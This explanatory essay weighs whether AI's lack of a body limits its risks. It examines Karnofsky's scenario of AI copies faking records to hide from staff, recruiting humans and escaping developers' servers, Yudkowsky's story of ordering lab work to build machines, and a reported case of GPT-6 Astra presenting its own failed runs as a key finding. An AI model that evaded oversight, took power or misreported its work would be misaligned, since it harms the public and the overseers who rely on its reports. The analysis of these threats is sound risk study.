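# Whether AI's lack of a body limits its catastrophic and economic risks

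## What it means to say that AI has no physical agency

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that run on computers in data centres, taking in and producing text, images and sound. They have no bodies. Whether this limits the damage they could do is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm. If a system that only handles information can do little harm, governments have time to respond and can treat AI much as they treat other software. They have less time if such a system can do great harm through machines and institutions that already take instructions from computers.

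Physical agency is the ability to bring about chosen changes in the material world, directly or through something else. The word "chosen" excludes side effects. A data centre's heat is not a sign of agency, because it is much the same whatever text the model produces. Indirect action does count, so a minister who orders a bridge has physical agency over it without doing any of the building. To say that AI has no physical agency is therefore a stronger claim than to say that it has no body, though people often confuse the two.

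### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system takes in information and puts out information.
2. Information alone moves nothing.
3. So AI can do harm only through a physical intermediary, some person or thing that turns the information into an effect.
4. Such intermediaries are scarce, slow or under human control.
5. So AI can do only limited harm in the near term.

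Several psychologists, computer scientists and economists hold some version of this view, and a number of AI researchers and company heads reject it. Both sides can agree on the first three lines. AI models output only information, even when they control a robot. The model produces a string of words or numbers, and the robot's motors produce the movement. Information alone moves nothing, but this is also true of the nerve signals a human brain sends, which need muscles to produce movement.

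The claim that harm needs a physical intermediary holds for injuries and broken equipment, but it must be read more broadly to cover financial loss. A thief who alters a bank balance has hardly moved an object, yet the victim is poorer because shops, landlords and courts honour the record. Someone who fears AI can accept this step too if "intermediary" covers both things that exert physical force and institutions that act on records.

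The whole argument then depends on the claim that intermediaries are scarce, slow or under human control. Unlike the earlier claims, which follow from what a computer is, this one depends on how many machines are online, how long a delivery takes and who checks a payment. It can therefore be true of one industry and false of another, or true in 2026 and false in 2033. The three limits also work differently. Scarcity caps the amount of harm. Slowness only delays the harm, and the delay helps little unless somebody is watching. Human control works as long as the humans in charge can recognise a harmful instruction and are willing to refuse it.

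The argument that AI's lack of a body limits its risks holds only if every route from AI to the physical world is too limited to cause the harm in question. A critic needs to find only one route that could cause that harm. Showing that AI could hijack a thermostat, for example, would not show that it could kill a million people.

### From text to a moving valve

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, generates text. A developer turns it into an AI agent by running it in a loop with software tools, so that it takes actions towards a goal and receives the results. Suppose an office manager asks such an agent to get the meeting room to 21 degrees by nine o'clock.

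Along with the request, the model receives a written list of available tools, one of which sets room temperatures. The model generates a short piece of text, known as a tool call, that gives the name of this tool, the room and the temperature in an agreed format. This is only text, and the room would stay cold if no other program read it. But an ordinary program that runs around the model detects the tool call, extracts the room and temperature, and sends them across the network to the heating system's API, a fixed set of requests that the system accepts from other software. The API checks that the request carries a valid key, and perhaps that 21 degrees is within an allowed range. Then it passes the number to the heating controller as the new set point, the temperature that the controller maintains.

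The rest of the machinery is decades old. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual arrangement as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller, which uses the reading and the set point to work out a command. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or circuit breaker, then carries out the command by turning the signal into movement or force.

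In the meeting room the sensor reads 17 degrees. A very simple controller might open the hot-water valve in proportion to the shortfall:

valve opening = K × (set point − measured temperature)

If K is 20 per cent per degree, a shortfall of four degrees opens the valve to 80 per cent. A small motor turns the valve, hot water reaches the radiator and the room warms up. At 20 degrees the valve is 20 per cent open, and at 21 it shuts. (Practical controllers usually add a correction for the heat the room keeps losing.) The program around the model can then feed the new reading back as text, and the model generates either another tool call or a message to the manager that the room is ready.

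The sensor, the controller, the valve and the network between them are operational technology (OT), which is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. NIST includes building automation, transport systems and industrial control in OT, and finds it in all sixteen sectors that the US government lists as critical infrastructure.

The model contributed only a line of text. The energy came from the boiler and the motor, which were already there, and the controller would have responded the same way to a timer or a person at a keyboard. Because a great deal of equipment is built to move when it receives information, the claim that "information alone moves nothing" is true but gives little reason to think a model can't cause physical effects.

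People can interrupt the same chain at several points. The developer can leave the heating tool off the list. The building's owner can withhold the key, narrow the allowed range or require a person to approve each change. Some OT has no automatic link at all. In an example from NIST, a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room, and control-centre staff then switch on an extra air conditioner themselves. How well such checks withstand an error or a deliberate attack in a power station or a waterworks depends on engineering and security, not on whether the model has a body.

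### The kinds of intermediary

The heating valve is an example of a connected machine, meaning equipment that does a fixed job when a signal arrives.

Markets and accounts are another kind of intermediary through which software can have physical effects. When a tenant pays rent by standing order, software issues the instruction each month, the bank changes two balances, and the tenant keeps the flat.

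People are a third means of turning digital instructions into physical action. A customer orders a meal on a phone, and a courier the customer has never met carries it across town.

Robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, differ from other connected machines in that they move around, or handle objects whose positions aren't fixed in advance. Language models have begun to control robots too. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI company Anthropic describing how its model Claude Fable 5.2 controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap.

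The three limits in the argument affect these intermediaries to different degrees. Capable robots are scarce. People are plentiful, but they take time, and they can ask what a job is for or call the police. A payment can go through in seconds, though banks look for suspicious ones. Connected machines are numerous and quick, but a valve, for example, can only open and close. An AI could also combine these routes. An agent with access to a bank account could pay a courier to collect a part and an electrician to fit it, and laboratory work in biology generally needs a supplier, instruments and a person with the skill to use them. Assessing each route alone will therefore miss some of what AI could do.

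### Every ability except a body

The argument that AI's lack of a body limits its risks is meant to hold even for a brilliant AI, so a fair test of it should assume a system with every mental ability and no limbs. Many doubts about the danger of AI concern its competence instead, which is a separate matter.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface available to a person who works remotely, including mouse, keyboard, video and internet access. It can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and millions of copies can run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for its own use.

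Such a system would have physical agency without a body, but the definition does not make the argument's conclusion false. Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world may hold the system back, so the claim that intermediaries are slow could still be true. He also calls the missing body the "best possible counterargument" to the fear that such a system could take over the world, then explains why he rejects that counterargument.

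AI agents in late 2026 do not match this description, but they can do a lot at a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model, since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra, that fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 coordinating over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days to produce a working operating system. However, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, none met its standard for employees.

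In an earlier round of that test, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria by which Epoch would judge a human's work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This was a failure of judgement that a body would not have prevented, and such failures may become less common as models improve. The evaluation group METR titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An argument for safety that relies on today's mistakes may well stop holding sooner than one that relies on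 the shortage of robots.

### What counts as limited harm, and by when

The argument's conclusion is that AI can do only "limited" harm. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the harm is limited, because they have different outcomes in mind.

Serious damage means harm at least roughly as bad as a wrecked transformer that leaves a town without power. At its most severe, it is catastrophe, which means harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of essential services, but short of extinction, the death of everyone. Economic loss means stolen money, lost output and lost jobs. It can occur without physical damage, even when an AI system does just what its owner wants. Amodei lists economic disruption, including mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, as a separate risk that would remain even if AI posed no security threat.

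These outcomes require very different amounts of physical agency. A catastrophe requires only one method to work once, on a large enough scale. Extinction would require reaching even people on remote islands and in submarines, and an AI system that outlasted them would need some way to keep its own power supply running. Some economic losses require only access to accounts. Evidence that AI could black out a region would therefore bear on catastrophe but very little on extinction. Proof that data centres cannot run for long without human technicians would count against some extinction scenarios, but not against a regional blackout.

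A takeover, in which an AI system or a group of people with AI seizes power, does not fit neatly under any of these headings, since it might kill billions or hardly anyone. Amodei contrasts seizing power, which requires enough strength to overcome everybody else, with causing great destruction, which even a weak actor can do wherever attack is much easier than defence.

If AI's lack of a body keeps it from doing physical work such as plumbing, AI threatens fewer jobs but also adds less to economic output, which should worry investors.

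"Near-term" is best read as roughly the next ten years, to about 2036. People who fear a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, used to place their most extreme worries perhaps a decade away and now place them in the next few years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A ten-year window covers both dates and allows for delay, since Amodei expects many of the effects on society to come a few years after the technology. Ten years is also long enough to build factories. A shortage of robots in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about the near term than it looks, because the argument depends on that shortage lasting into the 2030s.

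## The case that AI only handles information

People hold this view for different reasons, and one can be wrong even if another is right. Some think a language model is not the kind of thing that can act, because it passes on what people have written, much as a library does. Others argue that AI lacks a body that can keep itself going, or that it cannot skip slow experiments. Still others expect AI to become very capable but think its effects depend on firms, laws and habits, which change slowly.

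### Models as libraries and markets

Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use information that others have gathered. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's AI models belong in this group, and rejects the common view that they are intelligent agents in their infancy. Its four authors come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology.

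Their reasoning starts from how a language model is trained, which is by estimating how likely each sequence of words is from an enormous body of human text. The result is a compressed, imperfect summary of that text, and the model can generate new text from it. They compare this summary to a market price. A baker buying flour doesn't need to know about the harvest or the cost of diesel, because the price sums up both and leaves out the detail. Government statistics summarize a population in a similar way. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

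Farrell and colleagues think chatbots seem like somebody because people have always passed on information through invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and chatbots are the successors of those characters. A real agent perceives a changing world, acts on it, revises its picture of that world and comes up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues think that large models are fundamentally different from such an agent and that more data and computing power will not close the gap, though they accept that some other artificial system might one day. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

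The authors write that thinking of models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact". They say advances in print played an important role in the French Revolution. They also trace the 2008 financial crisis partly to central banks, which watched a few simple indicators while trouble built up in the housing market.

Farrell and Shalizi give a much worse example from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved to death. The false figures led to catastrophe because state officials had the power to seize food. So we can infer very little about how much harm a technology can do from the fact that it only handles information.

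The cultural-technology account is harder to reconcile with the AI agents of 2026. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to library card catalogues, but unlike a catalogue, an agent connected to a heating system can change the temperature of a meeting room. Because it acts and responds to the results, it fits part of Farrell and colleagues' description of an agent. It usually gets its goal from a person, however, so the 2026 wording, which denies only that models are *self-motivated* agents in the making, is easier to defend. A system without motives of its own can still cause harm, because somebody can give it a harmful goal or it can pursue a harmless goal by harmful means.

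Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that such systems are competent. They argue that every statistical model does better in common situations by doing worse in rare ones. A human official can use a strange case to understand the rule better, whereas an algorithm applies the pattern it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. They add that DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US government, gave open-ended tasks to language models and agents, often with very bad results. These weaknesses limit what an agent can achieve on purpose, but they don't reduce the risk of accidents, because an agent that fails without warning is more dangerous the more equipment it controls.

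James Evans, who wrote the 2025 paper with three others, has since co-written an essay in *Science* about agents. A friendly critic's blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), links that essay to the idea that many AI agents together could become superintelligent, as people in groups solve problems that no individual could. Even if a single model resembles a library, a large group of models with tools may behave quite differently.

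### A mind that cannot feed itself

In a 2023 post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, the researcher Blair Fix makes the case from biology by asking what an AI would eat for breakfast. A person's breakfast depends on farms and lorries, and on cells that turn food into energy without the person knowing how. Evolution rewards competence, by which Fix means the ability to survive and reproduce, and very little of that requires understanding. Bacteria, for example, thrive in extreme places without knowing any biochemistry.

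Fix argues that AI developers have copied only the conscious part of human ability, such as language, logic and chess, and that people supply everything else. He says ChatGPT's intelligence would last "a few seconds at best" if people stopped repairing and powering the computers that run it. He sees no evidence that anything except eons of evolution can produce a body that sustains itself, and he suggests that the best way to get artificial life would be to design a cell and let it evolve for a billion years. He concludes that without a self-sustaining body, the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero", because somebody would pull the plug on a system that went rogue.

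Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The paper attributes the fear of extinction to three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. On the third point, Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* reports Mueller's view that an AI could permanently escape human control only if it had something like robots to do its bidding, a power source and the infrastructure to maintain itself.

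AI depends on human maintainers today, and a later section covers how far that could change. An AI system that aimed to stay running would have a strong reason to keep electricians and engineers alive and working, at least until it could replace them.

A nuclear warhead can't feed, repair or reproduce itself, but needing people to maintain it doesn't make it harmless. Fix describes hammers, nuclear weapons and chatbots as tools whose danger lies in what people do with them. He also says that calculators, combined with physics, let people aim weapons precisely, with deadly results in the twentieth century. He therefore accepts that a bodiless tool can be very dangerous, but he classes that danger as human misuse. His estimate of zero risk applies to machines that conquer humanity and carry on without it.

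Even for extinction, the claim that the risk is "precisely zero" is too strong. An AI system could destroy the people who keep it running, either by helping a group spread a lethal disease or by pursuing a badly chosen goal. The system would then stop running too, which would be self-defeating if it aimed to survive. A self-defeating act is still possible, though, and Mueller himself thinks machines have no wish to survive.

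Fix's claim about evolution is also weaker than it sounds. Engineers have often reached the same result as nature by another method. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, a sceptic about superhuman AI, points out in a 2017 essay that birds flap their wings while aeroplanes use propellers and a fixed wing. A self-sustaining system of machines could make new circuits and throw the old ones away instead of healing them as a body heals a cut. Nobody has built such a system, but that doesn't show that it would take a billion years.

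Mueller's argument about goals also has a gap. He studied an AI that could score more points in a boat-racing game by going in circles than by winning the race. He seems right to read this as a flaw in the scoring, which programmers can correct, and not as a sign of a will. But the example also shows that software without a will can do something its makers never intended, so a machine's lack of desires does not make it safe. Programmers can correct the scoring and restart a game, but they can't undo an injury if a similar mistake first appears in equipment that can hurt people.

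Fix also dismisses the fear of lasting mass unemployment, but this argument doesn't depend on AI's lack of a body. He writes that firms earn revenue because other firms pay wages, so if they all replaced workers without creating new jobs, their sales would collapse and the replacement would stop. A reader objected beneath the post that this sounds like a tragedy of the commons, because each firm gains by cutting its own wage bill while the lost spending falls on everybody. Fix replied that he knew of no technology that had led to long-term mass unemployment.

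### Thinking and experimenting

Kelly's main objection concerns time. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he argues against the idea of the Singularity, a moment when machines improve themselves so quickly that they solve one technical problem after another. He quotes a scenario from its enthusiasts in which a new AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Within two days it receives by courier a set of proteins that assemble into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines.

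Kelly objects to this story's assumption that intelligence is all that is missing, which he calls "thinkism". The AI's lack of a body does not trouble him. He argues that no amount of reading and thinking will reveal how a cell ages, because the necessary data do not exist yet. People have to produce them by experiment, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

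Kelly argues in the 2017 essay that an AI can't replace the experiments with simulations. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so somebody has to check it against reality, which can't be sped up. He grants that simulations help researchers discard unpromising ideas.

A simple sum shows how much his point limits. Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster changes the total to

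4 ÷ 1,000 + 6 ≈ 6.004 years

The four years of thought shrink to about a day and a half, and the six years of experiments remain, however fast the thinking. But if better thinking halves the number of experiments that must be done in sequence, those six years fall to three, and a laboratory may be able to run other experiments side by side. How much faster science could go depends on how many experiments a very clever planner could avoid, which Kelly does not estimate.

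Protein folding, the first step in the scenario he mocked, supports each side in part. Farrell and Shalizi now mention it as a straightforward scientific use of AI. Computers became good at it by learning from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so the slow experiments came first, as Kelly would expect. But once the data existed, the computation was quick.

The thinkism argument applies most to harms that would require new knowledge of nature, such as those from an unheard-of tiny machine. It applies less where the knowledge already exists, since an attacker can use an old weapon. It hardly applies to software, because an attacker can often test a hostile program in seconds on a copy of its target. A decade also leaves time for a long series of experiments that each take a few months. When Kelly told readers in 2008 that they could relax, he was addressing people who expected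 the world to change overnight. He had no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed up science.

### The slow spread of technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and because they expect its effects to follow the pattern of earlier inventions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not calling AI unimportant.

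Narayanan described the stages of that pattern in a talk on the essay. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, perhaps an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users try the product, and much later organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own delays. A product has to be reliable as well as capable, and users have to learn what it is good for. Firms may need to reorganise, as factories did to use electricity. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, therefore takes decades.

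Narayanan uses figures for the United States to show the difference between trying AI and relying on it. About 40 per cent of adults were using generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. These figures go out of date quickly, but they show why counting users can exaggerate how far a technology has spread.

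*AI as Normal Technology* also splits the idea of superintelligence into capability and power, and it attributes human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. A system can be brilliant and still change very little. The guide argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. A better design alone would not get a new system bought, approved and installed.

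On this view, AI's benefits and risks both arise when people put it to use, and other people can step in at that point. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The speed depends largely on whether people still have to adapt to AI. An office that buys new software must change its routines, but an AI that could do a remote employee's whole job might fit into the existing ones. It would still need permission and have to wait for anything physical to be done. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

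They also warn that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument rests on slow diffusion, while the safety argument rests mainly on control, meaning checks that work even if a system's goals are not what its makers wanted. These checks include monitoring, fail-safes and the rule of least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its task requires. They believe such control is possible without scientific breakthroughs and is not especially hard. But these checks restrain an AI only if the person running it chooses to apply them, which a criminal will not do.

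### Attackers, resilience and Thompson's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion may delay economic change, but it does not delay misuse. A bank may spend years deciding whether to trust an AI agent with its accounts, while a thief can start using one the same day.

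For misuse they rely instead on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their chief precedent is computer security. Once hostile programs could spread by themselves over the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their products automatically and repairing them faster, and governments did not restrict computers. For years, some of the automatic tools have been better than any human at finding flaws, and anybody can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

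The authors argue that the same approach could work in biology, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, and these measures help whether or not AI was involved in the plot.

The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it brittle because it depends on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are common knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to everyone. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time. To maintain the barrier for longer, governments would have to control which models anyone could publish,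 and a cheaper way of training models could still break it suddenly.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the best things written about AI and agrees that its economic predictions fit most of the evidence so far, but he disagrees with it about safety. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he objects that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its abilities emerge in ways that its developers do not foresee. He argues that it could therefore quickly become dangerous in many new fields, as it already has in hacking and biology, and that this would justify extraordinary measures, including a ban on selling some products.

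They reply that such measures punish companies for what criminals might do, and restrict useful technology before anyone has shown the harm. This describes the costs fairly but does not answer the point about surprise. A government can screen DNA orders because it knows an attacker might place one, but it cannot block a method nobody has thought of. General preparations, such as backups and early warning, help against unforeseen attacks if society can recover from the damage, as it can from many catastrophes. They do not help with extinction, which can only be prevented because nobody would be left to recover.

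Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion raises another difficulty, because defences have to spread too. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to replace old computers that attackers can break into. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended and at real risk. The history of automatic testing gives some reassurance about large software companies, which repair their own products. It is weaker evidence about a small waterworks, which has to find the money and staff to install the repair. If restrictions on new models give defenders only a few more months, the outcome depends on how much such places can do in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's work on resilience so far "underwhelming".

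## The case that digital access is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor count on people having time to repair weak defences. Their opponents think an internet connection gives a capable enough AI all the physical agency it needs. Some argue that a superintelligence could invent technology far beyond ours and get people who don't know its purpose to build it. Others argue that AIs no smarter than a skilled person would suffice in large enough numbers.

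Amodei argues that an AI without a body could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the design and production of new robots. He also doubts that it would need to be physically present at all, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. This is true of ordinary business, but most of that work relies on contracts and courts, and an AI acting against its owner's wishes would have to fake that legal backing or use someone else's.

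### Inventing the missing machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could research how to build a better AI, break into software across the world and manipulate people. It could also make a fortune quickly, plan a takeover so well that nobody noticed in time, and design weapons cheap to build yet strong enough to defeat armies.

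Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, gave a more concrete story in 2022. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes it in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). The AI orders biological materials online, then pays or persuades someone to do a little laboratory work without knowing who the client is. The work produces a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly mocked a similar story in 2008.

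The commercial steps have some support, since companies make biological materials to order and people take jobs from clients they never meet. The technical step is conjecture, because nobody has built such a machine, let alone designed one without a long series of experiments. Yudkowsky calls the story a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would find a method at least as good. This makes his claim hard to test, because showing that this particular method would fail does not refute it.

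Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book-length version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. According to *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the book's second chapter offers scenarios in which the AI does not have to make scientific breakthroughs without experiments. That makes the argument more believable, but an AI that relies on experiments and existing methods has to wait for results and deliveries, which gives people more chances to notice what it is doing.

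### A skilled population on another planet

Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superintelligence. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he says that anyone who doubts what extreme intelligence could achieve can forget about it. The whole case for serious concern would still stand, in his view, if AI were never more capable than the most capable humans, because developers could copy it in enormous numbers. (He also discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.)

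In a blog post, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so should worry equally about a large population of AIs without bodies.

He describes how the AIs might do this. They could earn money from trading or research and recruit human allies through payment, deception, threats or promises. Those allies could rent servers and buy property where copies of the AI can run beyond the control of the companies that made them. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's own servers and fake the records so that staff see ordinary work. In either case, they could then develop weapons, have factories build robots, or break into enough computers to disable everybody else's equipment.

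In this post, Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs would want any of this and would cooperate with one another. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each system will hold the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this is no help if the AIs side with each other against people, because then what matters is the total strength of each side. His reply follows from the assumption that AIs would cooperate, but that assumption needs separate evidence.

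The comparison with another planet shows that distance alone is poor protection, and some of the steps are ordinary, since anyone can rent a server remotely. The earnings are more doubtful. Trading profits come largely from other traders, so a hundred million skilled newcomers could not each make what the best traders make now. People on another planet would also have their own power stations and factories, whereas AIs run on computers that humans own and can try to switch off, as a later section discusses. There is no known case of one population conquering another through remote communication alone, so the last steps rest on intuition.

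Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that even in the worst case, where the AIs win, it is really unclear whether everyone would die, because letting people live on Earth might take only a very small share of the AIs' resources.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

How could the population of AIs become so large? Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a while, so a developer that has just finished training has the means to run a great many copies. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums on numbers with decimal points. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second:

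10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI could thus run 300 million copies of it for a year, or 3.6 billion for a month. Three hundred million is 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion, and falls within his range of 5 to 10 per cent. It is also more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow as they earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

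The sum depends on five assumptions:

1. The first human-level system arrives in about 2036, and can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do.
2. Training it takes 10^30 FLOP.
3. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
4. Its developer uses as much computing power to run copies as it used for training.
5. Each copy achieves about as much as a skilled person.

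Karnofsky takes his compute figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is ten times its central estimate of what will be available in 2036. Using both central estimates would cut his 300 million copies to 3 million. He says the report's overall central forecast would strengthen his point, but this is because that forecast has human-level AI arriving later. An earlier arrival would weaken his point, because after a training run of 10^28 FLOP, the hardware used to train the system could run only about 3 million copies for a year.

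A training run of 10^30 FLOP, Karnofsky's figure, would use about 50,000 times as much computation as the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Counting AGIs*, a similar calculation from 2024, cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, a pace that would reach 10^30 FLOP in about 2030. According to the article, computing power is unlikely to keep growing that fast unless AI transforms the economy, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. So 10^30 FLOP by 2036 is plausible but far from certain.

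*Counting AGIs* counts only the copies that the training hardware could run, on the grounds that rivals would hold most other chips and a government might forbid using outside computers. This limit may be too cautious. A commenter objected that a company able to turn computing power into skilled labour could outbid every other customer for rented machines. Another answered that existing contracts would slow the company down, which seems right for the first months but not over several years. Copies might also soon be running all over the world if somebody stole or leaked the model.

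### How many agents today's hardware could run

Researchers have since made similar estimates for real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure GPT-5 was doing the work of some 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person does for the same work. It used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

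Combining the two methods gives a middle estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range happens to match Karnofsky's count. If each worker needs 10^14 FLOP per second, the same hardware would support about 3.5 million workers on eight-hour days. Given the uncertainty, that is close enough to 7 million to make Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed per worker look reasonable.

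01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital workers. It assumes that 60 per cent of about 6 million advanced chips are running models, and that each worker generates 100 tokens a second continuously. Epoch AI estimates a much larger stock of chips, equal to about 16 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, in operation at the end of 2025. With that stock, the blog's method would give about 18 million workers. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, assumes that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, the same stock would support 32 million workers if every chip were running models.

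These numbers are all below 1 per cent of the world's working-age population, but they are growing quickly. The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would turn 18 to 32 million workers into roughly 500 to 900 million by the end of 2028, even if models became no cheaper to run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming. Is there work for them?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the current building programme could support more AI agents than there are workers in the United States. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that one leading company will be running a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its computing power. That forecast assumes superintelligence and large gains in efficiency, so it is much more speculative than a count of chips.

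The size of the AI population that Karnofsky assumed in 2022 is now one of the better-supported parts of his case. His assumption that each copy matches a skilled person is weaker. Epoch AI warns that its 7 million AI workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because it counted only tasks that AI can already perform. Adding copies does not help with a task that no copy can do, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots that a million different people would not.

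Although an attempt to overpower every government might need hundreds of millions of capable AI agents, one agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe if it found a method that worked.

### Noah Smith's change of mind

Smith used to think that language models (LLMs) had no way to destroy humanity. *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023) lists the ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, biological weapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and finds no plausible path from a chatbot to any of them. Smith concluded that "all they do is talk," and only when somebody tells them to. He argued that it would be remarkably silly to base a nuclear launch decision on a chatbot's text, that robots do not act by reading text, and that a terrorist who got instructions from a chatbot could have found them with a search engine. He added that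 cults and despots already talk people into destroying themselves, and that a chatbot's first attempts to do so would probably be on a smaller scale, which would put everyone on guard.

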